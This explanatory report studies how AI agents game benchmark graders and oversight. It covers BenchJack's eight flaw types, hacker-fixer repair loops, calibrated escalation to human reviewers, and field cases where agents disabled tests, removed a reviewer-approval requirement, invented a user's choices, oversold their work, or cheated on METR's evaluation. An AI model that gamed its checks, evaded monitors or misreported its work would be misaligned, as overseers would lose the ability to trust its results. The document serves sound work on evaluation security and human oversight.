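An audit of past runs finds a loophole only after an agent has used it. Researchers can instead attack a benchmark themselves and repair the flaws they find. A successful attack proves that the checker accepts worthless work, but not that agents would find the same trick on their own.

### High scores without solving anything

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) present BenchJack, a tool that automates such attacks. It directs a coding agent, in this case Claude Code, through three stages. The agent first maps how the benchmark scores tasks and where the grader reads anything that a tested agent could have written. It then looks for eight kinds of flaw:

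- The agent and the grader share an environment.
- The agent can reach the reference answers.
- The grader runs code that the agent supplied.
- The agent's output can carry instructions to an AI judge.
- Loose text matching accepts wrong answers.
- The scoring logic has gaps, such as not counting a crash as a failure.
- The grader trusts results that the agent could have written.
- The agent has permissions that the task does not require.

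Finally, the agent writes an exploit, runs it and improves it until the score stops rising. The exploit must run the benchmark in the official way, without altering it beforehand, and use only information and actions available to a model during the evaluation.

Wang and colleagues used BenchJack to attack ten well-known benchmarks of coding, web browsing, desktop and command-line work. It found 219 flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a single task. On the tenth, AgentBench, its exploit worked on 300 of 903 tasks.

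The number of flaws is a poor measure of the damage, because most flaws affected either one task or the whole benchmark, and a single benchmark-wide flaw can make every score meaningless. The usual causes were a shared environment and a grader that trusted results the agent could have written.

Some flaws can be found without an elaborate attack. Wang and colleagues recommend running an agent that submits empty answers, because any task that gives it points has faulty scoring. The delivery company could also run its ten tests on the unrepaired program. If all ten pass, the tests don't detect the bug.

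### Patching and attacking again

Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent patch each benchmark. The original exploits almost all stopped working, but when BenchJack attacked the patched versions, it found new ones. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. These are some of the results after one round of patches:

| Benchmark | Tasks still exploitable |
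|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 228 of 241 (95%) |
| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 (90%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| NetArena | 3,487 of 5,030 (69%) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 171 of 731 (23%) |
| OSWorld | 29 of 369 (8%) |
| WebArena | 52 of 812 (6%) |

According to Wang and colleagues, the best predictor of whether a patch held was whether the grader's evidence came from somewhere the agent could not alter. In Terminal-Bench, the agent fully controls the machine that later runs the tests, so it could undermine each new protection. The patches to SWE-Bench Pro cut off the network and moved the reading of test results outside the agent's environment.

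Most of the difference between SWE-Bench Pro's 23% and SWE-bench Verified's 80% comes from the programming languages of their projects rather than from this separation, which Wang and colleagues credit for it. The new attack on Pro worked only on Python projects, which account for 266 of Pro's 731 tasks, and it succeeded on 64% of those 266. SWE-bench Verified consists entirely of Python projects, so 64% is the fairer figure to compare with 80%.

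Two more rounds of patches and attacks brought the four most securely designed benchmarks (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro) below 10%, and WebArena and OSWorld reached zero. Three of the four started near 100% and AgentBench started at about 33%, though the paper describes all four as falling from near 100%.

A rate of zero can also mean that a patch has made tasks impossible to pass. One of the OSWorld patches automatically gives a score of zero on any task whose expected answer comes from the machine the agent controls. This stops agents from faking those answers, but honest agents fail those tasks too.

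### Why the loop needs an honest solver

A lower rate of successful attacks is an improvement only if the checker still accepts honest work, because nobody can game a checker that rejects everything. BenchJack's loop of attacker and patcher does not test whether honest work still passes. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) adds an agent to test this.

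They first measured how common the problem is by telling three leading models to pass 1,968 tasks from five command-line benchmarks without solving them. The models saw the task descriptions but not the checkers' code, and they succeeded on 323 tasks (16%). A follow-up paper, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), revises this to 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%). Both papers report the same 3,632 gamed runs, so the revision probably comes from matching runs to tasks differently. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, the count rose from 13 to 47 of 89 tasks, so the estimates for single benchmarks are unreliable.

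Each round of the repair loop has three steps:

1. An attacker tries up to three times to get full marks without doing the task. If it fails every time, the loop ends.
2. A fixer studies the successful attack and patches the checker.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly. If it fails, the loop discards the patch and shows the fixer what went wrong.

The attacker and fixer both used Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly weak model. To compensate, the attacker could read the checker's code, and fixers shared patches between tasks that used the same scoring software.

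Zhong and colleagues tested the loop on KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics chips. To save time, they replaced the solver with a stored reference solution. This turned out to be a revealing mistake. The fixer blocked a standard function that honest programs normally use, and the loop did not notice because the reference solution never called it. The researchers later had the fixer relax the two protections that were too strict. The table gives the results when a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, attacked the checker or worked honestly:

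| Checker | Attacks using published exploits that succeed | Unaided attacks that succeed | Honest solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Round 5, as the loop left it | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 5, relaxed | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| Final, as the loop left it | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Final, relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The round 5 checker looked almost secure only because it rejected everything. The final checker was a real improvement, since it still stopped every attack after the researchers relaxed it. However, they generated the attacks once and rescored the same programs against each checker, so no attacker could adapt.

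Results on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, where an AI model did act as solver, were more modest. The success rate fell from 50% to 39% for attacks using published exploits and from 39% to 17% for unaided attacks. The checkers also accepted fewer honest attempts, 65% instead of 76%. In one task about debugging a statistical model, the fixer added tests that compared the agent's calculations with a reference. These tests stopped agents from faking the result but also rejected honest solutions that had changed the calculation for good reasons. When a solver succeeds after a patch, at least one honest solution still passes, but the patch may reject others.

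### Attackers who can read the checker

Zeng and colleagues strengthened the method by copying only the agent's required output into a separate environment for grading and by requiring each patch to pass three checks. A reviewer checks whether the patch weakens the tests or changes the task, the new checker must accept a stored collection of honest solutions, and a solver must complete the task from scratch. In one task, a patch accepted all 11 stored solutions, and only the fresh solver revealed that it would have discarded a file that a new honest solution needed.

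The repairs again relied on a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna. These are the results when Claude Opus 5 attempted 102 Terminal-Bench tasks:

| Checker | Honest attempts accepted | Unaided attacks that succeed | Attacks with the checker's code that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 70% | 99% |
| Separate grading only | 94% | 30% | 96% |
| Separate grading and up to 15 rounds of repair | 91% | 12% | 63% |
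| The same, without checks on patches | 71% | 8% | 58% |

The checks on patches were worthwhile, since they preserved 20 percentage points of honest success and let through only slightly more attacks. Repeated attacks also helped. After the loop, 63% of attacks by an agent that could read the checker still succeeded, compared with 83% after a single repair that used the same checks and up to 15 successful attacks collected in advance.

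Even so, 63% is a high rate. The gap was wider on KernelBench. After the repairs, none of Opus 5's unaided attacks succeeded, but 81% succeeded when it could read the checker. The low rates for unaided attacks depend heavily on keeping the checker secret. That is a problem for public benchmarks, whose scoring code is often online, and for training, where rewards gradually reveal how the checker works.

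### Closing one route or every route found

The audit by Luo and colleagues ended with three repairs to tasks that agents could pass by finding hidden information. They distinguish two standards for such repairs. A repair achieves route closure if replaying the recorded exploit no longer retrieves the information. It achieves empirical channel closure if no fresh attempt retrieves the information by any route, for a stated set of agents, settings and number of attempts.

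In the first case, an agent had copied the published fix from a coding task's version history. A field in the task's configuration also pointed to the fix, but the evaluation software ignored that field, so editing it would have had no effect. The human repair and the automated repair both removed the fix from the environment the agent used. Replaying the exploit then failed, and fresh runs passed legitimately.

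In another task, agents had to reconstruct the description of an industrial robot from its parts. Three models had instead downloaded published descriptions from different places. Blocking one address would not have been enough, so Luo and colleagues cut off external network access. Each model then made three fresh attempts, and the only pass was one by Fable 5. The repaired task was much harder, but an honest agent could still solve it.

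The remaining case shows why replay is not enough. A repair blocked the recorded route through the version history, so the replay failed as intended and the task appeared secure. But the repair left a readable copy of a hidden test elsewhere, and when agents attempted the repaired task afresh, one run in seven found and read it. Luo and colleagues then removed the copy and retested the task with up to four attempts by each of two models. One attempt passed legitimately, and none accessed the hidden test.

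That last result is reassuring but weak evidence. If agents could still find the information in one run out of seven, all eight runs would come out clean about 29% of the time. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that clean test runs don't guarantee the channel is closed, and their evidence covers only three tasks.

### CAISI's preventive measures

CAISI changed its evaluations after finding cheating in its records. It now runs coding evaluations entirely offline, but lets agents in cybersecurity evaluations install software packages and visit a short list of approved sites. These limits also block honest uses of the internet, as did Cursor's sealed rerun of SWE-Bench Pro. Hamin and Edelman mention a test in which blocking a site that hosted many benchmarks reduced a model's performance by about 15%.

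Evaluators can also protect the files used in scoring, for example by restoring the original tests before running them. This does little harm in a bug-fixing task, but it would be unfair in a task that requires agents to improve the tests. Extra hidden tests may catch hard-coded answers, but someone has to write them, and a test that is too narrow will reject good work, as the fixer's tests did in the statistical task.

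To remove leaked solutions, benchmark designers have to search configuration files, version histories and leftover files. Sometimes they also remove information that an honest programmer would use, such as the reasons for earlier changes. AI reviewers still need the intended solutions, so CAISI suggests that designers could share them only on request, which makes them harder for agents to find.

A task's own software may also need repair. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, a revision of the benchmark that tests whether agents can exploit known vulnerabilities, describes two main fixes that stopped agents from cheating and lowered their success rates.

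Clarifying a benchmark's rules takes less work. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench told agents to use only the information provided and not to look up further details of the flaw. Read literally, this barred agents from downloading the target program's source code, which human researchers often do and CAISI considered reasonable. The new rules allow agents to inspect the source code but not to look up analyses of the flaw or ready-made attacks. They also state that causing the required damage without exploiting the flaw counts as a failure. With clearer rules, CAISI's AI reviewers also raised fewer false alarms.

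Unenforced rules put agents that follow them at a disadvantage. When violations are rare, CAISI suggests finding and discarding the affected runs afterwards. When violations are common, an AI judge can automatically fail the runs that contain them, but it lowers an agent's score whenever it fails an honest run by mistake. If an agent honestly solves 60% of its tasks and the judge wrongly fails 5% of those successes, the agent's score falls to 57%.

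### Prevention or detection?

Past scores on an exploitable benchmark may still be reliable. BenchJack's exploits worked on nearly every task in SWE-bench Verified, but Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* reports successful cheating in only about 0.3% of CAISI's runs on that benchmark, a lower bound. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show models using these exploits in ordinary evaluations, and that some may be hard for a model to devise. All eight published exploits that Zhong and colleagues tried on Terminal-Bench came from human researchers.

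Prevention still has a strong advantage because one good repair protects every later run, and nobody has to judge what the agent intended. It is especially worthwhile in training, where exploits that earn reward spread. An evaluator with limited time should probably start by separating the grader from the agent, since this blocks many exploits and did not reduce honest success in Zeng and colleagues' main test.

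Such repairs do not work for some tasks. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a task that requires an agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. The test environment ends in the same state if the agent only deletes the file, so checking that state cannot reveal whether the agent overwrote the file first. A transcript could show whether it did.

Evaluators also still need to review transcripts after a repair, because a test in which every attack fails covers only the agents and effort used in it. If 20 fresh attacks all fail, the same attacker's true success rate could still be almost 14%, and a more capable agent may do better. Evaluators should therefore record which models attacked the repaired task, how many attempts they had and whether they could read the checker, and should repeat the test when a stronger model becomes available.

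## Studies of routing uncertain cases to human reviewers

Even with repairs and better judges, automatic checks cannot settle every case, and most evaluators pass the rest to people. Whether this works depends on which cases people receive and how well they judge them.

### How many flags people have to read

Suppose the delivery company has 10,000 outputs to check and a detector with 85% recall and a 5% false positive rate, close to what METR's best judges achieved. The number of flags, and what each flag means, depend on how often the agent games its tests:

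| | Agent games 1% | Agent games 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Flags raised | 580 | 2,900 |
| Flags that are right | 85 (15%) | 2,550 (88%) |
| Outputs not flagged | 9,420 | 7,100 |
| Gamed outputs among them | 15 (0.2%) | 450 (6.3%) |

At ten minutes per flag, reading every one would take about 97 hours in the first case and 483 in the second. But the company may not need to read them all. Chow's reject option, named after C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in the 1950s, sends a case to a human reviewer only when the expected cost of an automatic decision exceeds the cost of a review.

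Let p be the probability that the agent gamed a particular output. Accepting the output has an expected cost of p × (cost of a missed case), and rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of a wrong rejection). A review is worthwhile if it costs less than either, which means that

review cost ÷ cost of a missed case < p < 1 − (review cost ÷ cost of a wrong rejection).

Suppose a review costs £10, accepting a gamed repair costs £200 in wrong charges, and rejecting an honest repair costs £50 in repeated work. Engineers should then review every repair that has a 5% to 80% chance of being gamed. If the agent games 1% of its repairs, a flagged repair has a 15% chance of being gamed, so engineers should review the flagged repairs and accept the rest. If the agent games 30%, a flagged repair has an 88% chance of being gamed and an unflagged one has a 6.3% chance, so the company should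 reject the flagged repairs without review and engineers should review the unflagged ones.

When the detector gives a score, the same rule determines the threshold for review. A given score implies a lower probability of gaming when gaming is rare, so the threshold should start high and fall as gaming spreads. An adaptive threshold that holds the alarm rate constant rises instead.

### From a judge's confidence to a guarantee

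Chow's rule requires a reliable probability, but AI judges tend to be overconfident. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) studied judges that predict which of two answers people will prefer. On one benchmark, the probability GPT-4 assigned to its verdicts differed from its actual rate of agreement with people by about 22 percentage points on average.

Their alternative, called simulated annotators, shows the judge a few examples of one person's past choices and asks for a verdict, then repeats this with examples from other people. The judge's confidence in an answer is the average of the probabilities from these runs. If five simulated annotators prefer answer A with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the judge chooses A with a confidence of 0.7. This method reduced the average error in GPT-4's confidence to under 10 points. However, examples with random labels reduced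 it to 11, so most of the benefit apparently came from averaging over several prompts, not from imitating people.

Jung and colleagues next choose a threshold, using about 500 cases that people have already judged. They start with a very strict threshold and count how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases above it. They use that count to calculate an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement. They then lower the threshold step by step and keep the last threshold before the upper limit exceeds the rate they will tolerate.

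For example, suppose the company tolerates 10% disagreement and wants to be 90% sure that the true rate is no higher. If the judge disagrees with people on 12 of the 200 cases above a threshold, the upper limit on the true rate is about 9%, so the threshold passes. With 16 disagreements, the observed rate is 8%, but the upper limit is about 11%, so the threshold fails.

The judges form a cascade. Mistral-7B, a small model, judges each case first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the case goes to GPT-3.5 and then to GPT-4, each with its own threshold. If GPT-4 is also unsure, the system abstains, which leaves the case for a person. Jung and colleagues repeated the procedure on 1,000 random divisions of the data:

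| Task | Target agreement with people | Cases the judges decided | Cases left over | Repetitions that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing summaries | 90% | 55.7% | 44.3% | 90.8% |
| Comparing chatbot answers | 85% | 63.2% | 36.8% | 91.0% |
| Comparing chatbot answers | 80% | 77.6% | 22.4% | 90.5% |

When GPT-4 judged every case, it never met the first two targets. When its threshold was chosen from the observed disagreement alone, without the upper limit, it met them only about half the time.

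The method leaves people with a lot of work, and with the harder cases. In a sample of the chatbot comparisons, human annotators agreed with the majority 90% of the time on cases the judges had decided, but 82% of the time on cases they had left to people. The cascade cost about a fifth as much as GPT-4 alone with the 80% target and one simulated annotator, but 2.8 times as much with the 85% target and five simulated annotators, even though it would have decided almost as many cases with one.

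A system's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases but only 29.6% of the second's, presumably because the second system's errors were easier to identify.

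### Looking for evidence before asking a person

Sometimes a judge is uncertain only because it lacks a fact. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a system that can search the web before abstaining. The judge evaluates whether an answer to a factual question is correct, and its uncertainty is higher the more evenly it divides its probability between "true" and "false". If the uncertainty exceeds one threshold, the system retrieves three search results and the judge evaluates the answer again. If the new uncertainty exceeds a second threshold, the system abstains.

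Badshah and colleagues choose both thresholds on labelled cases, using an upper limit on the error rate much as Jung and colleagues do. These are the average results for one small judge, Qwen3-8B, on an easier and a harder set of questions:

| Permitted error rate | Easier questions: decided | Error rate | Harder questions: decided | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 3% | 0% | – |
| 10% | 63% | 8% | 4% | 5% |
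| 15% | 91% | 14% | 49% | 13% |
| 20% | 100% | 16% | 74% | 18% |
| 25% | 100% | 16% | 96% | 23% |

On another set of questions, with a permitted error rate of 20%, searching raised the share of cases this judge could decide from 7% to 82%. But in 14% to 29% of cases the search results made the judge less certain, so the second threshold is necessary. At a permitted error rate of 5%, none of the four judges tested decided more than about a fifth of the cases on any benchmark.

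The average error stayed within the limit in every setting, but the evidence is weaker than the word "guarantee" implies. The proof assumes a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, while the main experiments searched many pairs for the one that decided the most cases. Badshah and colleagues report a stricter version that corrects for this search. In the main results, the labels treated as correct came from another small model that compared each answer with a reference, and no person reviewed the undecided cases.

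### When the judge is confident and wrong

A judge can meet a limit on its overall error rate and still miss rare gaming. If the agent games 1% of its outputs, a judge that confidently calls everything honest is wrong only 1% of the time, so it meets a 5% limit without catching any gamed outputs. The company would have to set its limit well below the rate of gaming, and a strict limit requires many labelled cases. To be 95% confident that the agent gamed fewer than 0.1% of the accepted outputs, the company would need to audit about 3,000 of them and find no gaming.

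Both methods also assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others. They still met their target in more than 90% of repetitions. When Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches three months later, many of the retrieved pages had changed, but the error rate stayed within the limit.

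These results are reassuring for ordinary change, but the chatbots and websites were not adapting to the judge. An agent trained against a judge adapts to it and may learn errors on which the judge is confident, which would then never reach a human reviewer. Escalating uncertain cases is therefore a much better safeguard against gaps in a judge's knowledge than against an agent that has learned to fool it.

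*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that claims a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule has J requirements and the organiser checks one at random, the check will catch a false claim with a probability of at least 1/J, whatever the system answers. This needs no calibration data, because the probability comes from the organiser's own random choice.

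The company can apply the same idea to the outputs its judge confidently accepts. If the agent gamed a share r of them, the probability that a random sample of n includes at least one gamed output is

1 − (1 − r)^n.

If r = 1%, it takes about 300 reviews to have a 95% chance of including a gamed output, as with the random audits of unflagged runs described earlier. This number is almost the same for 10,000 outputs as for a million. In the earlier example with 30% gaming, 46 random reviews of unflagged outputs would have a 95% chance of including a gamed one. If the gaming rate were 1% instead, only 0.2% of the unflagged outputs would be gamed, and 300 reviews would have about a 60% chance of missing them all. Random sampling is good for discovering that a detector is missing something common, but it is a slow way to find the last few cases.

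A single gamed output in a sample of 300 also gives a poor estimate of the rate, which could be anything from less than 0.01% to about 1.8%, so the company should sample more. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a similar problem in testing a judge. If 2% of outputs are defective, a random sample of 100 contains about two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. One solution is to test the judge on equal numbers of routine, borderline and defective outputs, then weight the results by how common each group is.

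A simulation of US food-assistance payments in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) gives some idea of what reviewing unflagged cases adds. When people reviewed only the cases an AI detector flagged, lowering the detector's success rate from 100% to 60% reduced the number of jurisdictions that met an error target from 21 to 17. The number fell only from 27 to 25 when people also reviewed unflagged cases.

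### How accurate are the reviewers?

These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every gamed output they read. If they notice only half, the sample has to grow from about 300 to about 600 for the same chance of finding gaming that affects 1% of outputs. The range of gaming probabilities that justify a review also narrows, from 5–80% to 10–27% with the delivery company's costs and a reviewer who never rejects honest work.

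People can improve on an AI judge that is more accurate than they are. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI system check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI system judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the system was least confident, its accuracy was 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for the people. Giving people only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

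The reviewers did better still when they saw the search results and quotations the AI system had found, without its reasoning or verdict, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of this gain probably came from practice, because many of these reviewers may have taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, practised reviewers with no help reached 90.3%, and the quotations no longer made a measurable difference.

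*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) studied what happens when training rewards a model for outputs that people are likely to approve. Students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. They accepted 29.6% of the model's wrong programs before this training and 47.9% after it, although the model had barely improved at the task. After training, its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests the students wrote. The students did worse on these programs despite spending slightly longer on them.

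The cause is disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major faults in the training set-up. In a second task, answering questions about stories, the model was usually given too little of the story to answer correctly, and the reward model was given none of it. When Chandna and colleagues corrected these faults and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. The original experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, but it shows that a flawed reward can produce work that gets past human reviewers more often.

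Later studies found that people also miss errors nobody trained a model to hide. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily noticed faulty work when a check visibly failed, but when the defect passed the checks, they often missed it and remained highly confident. Some ran only general checks that could not reveal the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. A gamed output resembles these defects because it also passes the checks.

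Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 people use an agent that operates websites. The participants could read its steps and correct it, but 16 of the 31 completed attempts at three set tasks still ended in a wrong result. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

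Reviewers can also miss gaming because they are tired or because it is rare. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises a well-established finding that people detect fewer signals as signals become rarer and as they spend longer watching. This is a particular concern for random samples of confident cases, since nearly all of them should be honest. The company could add some outputs it knows are gamed to these samples, which would make gaming less rare and measure how much of it the reviewers catch.

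High overall agreement between reviewers can hide how unreliable they are on rare cases. For *CoworkerBench* (2026), a benchmark of office work, two people judged whether the situation in each of 99 tasks was realistic. When one reviewer answered "yes," the other agreed 92.1% of the time, but when one answered "no," the other agreed only 30.0% of the time. An evaluator should therefore report agreement on suspected gaming separately from overall agreement.

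### Making a review cheaper

Reviewers spend most of their time finding the right place to look. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured this with an AI reviewer checking company accounts that contained planted errors. The reviewer caught about a third of the errors when it could look up only one line of the original statement, and all of them when it could look up nine. The experiment did not test human reviewers, but it suggests why CAISI's reviewers list the relevant messages for each suspected case. With that list, an engineer can go straight to the step where the agent opened a forbidden source instead of reading hours of transcript.

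Some gaming can't be traced to a single step. In Prasad and colleagues' coin-flip task, agents gamed the public score by trying many models and keeping whichever happened to do best. Each step looked reasonable, and the AI judges typically cited about half of the steps as evidence. Dividing such a transcript among several people could make the gaming even harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which each person saw only one step of an argument, and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

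Splitting a review into small checks also creates more opportunities for mistakes. If a reviewer does each check correctly 98% of the time, and any failed check leads to rejection, an honest output passes all ten checks only 82% of the time. Zhang and colleagues show that small checks are still better when a single large check would be too hard for a person to do reliably.

The content shown to a reviewer matters as much as the amount. When Jain and colleagues showed people an AI system's reasoning and verdict, they did better where the system was right and worse where it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not measurably improve. Practised reviewers became less accurate when they were also shown the system's verdict and confidence. A flag sent to an engineer should therefore link to the relevant commands and files but leave out the judge's conclusion, at least until the engineer has reached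 their own.

Human review can become faster without becoming more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster than with the old display, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. In an earlier comparison of three designs, people found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process. Those who accepted wrong answers often said the process had seemed reasonable.

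The agent's work can make review harder too. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that agents' code changes are consistently longer than the reference solutions. They also argue that tests written by the agent are not independent evidence, since the reviewer has to check them as well as the code. The delivery company could save its engineers time by asking the agent for the smallest change that fixes the fault and by running tests that the agent did not write.

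## Reports from real use: surveys, everyday transcripts and two contested evaluations

In the studies of human review, researchers chose the cases and usually knew the right answers. Organisations that use agents every day have neither advantage, and most of what is known about how they check agents' work comes from their own reports.

### How organisations check their agents

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed developers between April and November 2025. They received 306 survey responses, 86 of them about agents in production or pilot use. Only 31 of those respondents answered the question about evaluation, and they could name several methods:

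| Method | Share | Respondents this implies |
|---|---|---|
| People check the outputs | 74% | 23 |
| An AI judge | 52% | 16 |
| Rules | 42% | 13 |

With so few answers, the true share that uses human checking could be from about 57% to 86%, even if the sample were random. The counts for AI judges and rules differ by only three respondents. The sample was not random, because the researchers recruited through their own events, an online course and professional networks. They advise against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

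Twelve of the 31 respondents (about 39%) combined an AI judge with human checking. Sixteen used a judge, so about four of those apparently had no human checking. All the interviewed teams that used a judge also used human checking. Two of these teams have the judge score its confidence in each response. They send the low-confidence cases to experts and check a random sample of the rest. This arrangement is sound if someone has calibrated the judge's confidence.

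One of the two teams has an agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers. Mistakes in this work show up only later, as financial losses or delayed approvals, so the team can't quickly test the agent's output. Coding teams can compile and test a program within minutes, but Pan and colleagues found that most agents do work that has no such quick test, which probably explains why people do so much of the checking.

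In this survey, human checking means that experts, operators or users confirm that an output is correct, which would catch many accepted errors but few unearned passes. The agents also had less opportunity for gaming than those in the benchmark audits. In the survey, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and some interviewed teams allowed their agents only to read data. Most interviewed teams used models without further training, so the models were not learning to evade those teams' checks. They may still have learned to game checks during their developers' training.

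### What developers do when they review

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, and reviewed the result. They rarely watched it work in real time, probably because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

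The developers talked most about reviewing the finished work. One developer said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." But agents write a lot of code, and after each correction the developer has to read it again in case the agent changed something else. Many therefore relied on shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it did.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
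- They skimmed the code and the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject themselves.

These shortcuts save time with an honest agent, but an agent that games its tests would get past all of them. The hard-coded delivery charges pass every visible test, and the agent doesn't have to mention the hard-coding in its plan or summary. One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if the tests captured everything the designer wanted, which is true, but few test suites come close to that. Another felt safer when two different agents gave similar answers, but agreement is weak evidence that the answers are right if the underlying models tend to make the same mistakes.

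The interviews, held in July and August 2025, show that experienced people take these shortcuts, but not how many errors get through as a result. Agents now work for much longer without help, which makes a full review harder and real-time monitoring more important.

### Misbehaviour in ordinary coding sessions

Transcripts can show what such reviews miss. One group of researchers searched 8,600 real coding sessions, from the public SWE-chat collection and their own work, for two kinds of misbehaviour. In "overselling", the agent leads the user to believe that the work is more complete or better tested than the transcript supports. In "monitor evasion", the agent weakens a check on its own work without permission, for example by disabling tests or skipping a required review. A bypass counted even if the agent disclosed it or thought it harmless. Much like CAISI's definition of cheating, this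 definition disregards the agent's motive.

The researchers called a case severe if it involved flagrant conduct or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching production. In one session, a faulty tool returned sixteen empty answers to questions meant for the user. The agent invented the user's choices and saved them as decisions for other agents to follow. In another, the agent removed the requirement for a reviewer's approval, added its code to the main version of the software, and then restored the requirement.

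Claude Opus 5 judged the transcripts against a detailed rubric for each behaviour. To refine the rubrics, the researchers checked severe cases from 100 random sessions and compared the verdicts with a small set they had labelled by hand. They also had GPT-5.6 Sol argue that each severe case was innocent and then decide whether the verdict should stand. The researchers read the cases on which the two models disagreed.

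The researchers found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of sessions as severe evasion, about half of its severe evasion flags would be wrong. The researchers designed their procedure to avoid such false positives, but the judge may also have missed real cases. It had particular trouble detecting omissions, such as an agent calling its work ready without having started the required review, because this requires checking the entire transcript.

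Almost half of the severe evasion cases came from a single user, possibly because that user's projects had explicit rules about review. Many other sessions contained no check that an agent could evade. The 1.9% therefore probably understates how often agents evade checks in sessions that have them, and a company with strict review rules could see a higher rate. The figures also can't be used to rank models, because different models did different work.

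Agents often justified a bypass by calling it pragmatic for a small change. They also claimed that failing tests were unrelated to their work, but seldom checked. A company could require evidence for that claim, such as results from running the same tests on the code before the agent's changes.

OpenAI has published a lower figure for a different set of behaviours. It took real coding tasks from its employees' work and had GPT-5.6 Sol respond in place of an earlier model. In about 1 task in 400, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the new model did something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as inventing research results or uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. At that rate, a company that ran 10,000 such tasks a month would have about 25 of these cases, but a random review of 300 tasks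 would miss them all nearly half the time.

### Three scores for one model

The same model caused trouble for METR, which tried to measure its "50% time horizon" in June 2026. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In some runs the model obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs:

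| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimate | 95% interval | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have done these tasks honestly |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Cheating shows the same ability as doing the task |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining runs are a fair sample |

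The three rules can give different time horizons for the same behaviour. Suppose a model attempts a 20-hour task five times, and it passes honestly once, fails honestly once and cheats three times. Its success rate is 20% under the first rule, 80% under the second and 50% under the third, so its time horizon is below 20 hours, above 20 hours or exactly 20 hours, respectively.

METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. The first is probably too low, since Cursor's sealed rerun of SWE-Bench Pro suggests that agents can honestly solve many of the tasks on which they take shortcuts. The second lies far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. The third leaves out the cheating runs, which removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so the upper end of its interval is nearly 900 times the lower end. All three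 also depend on METR having found the cheating.

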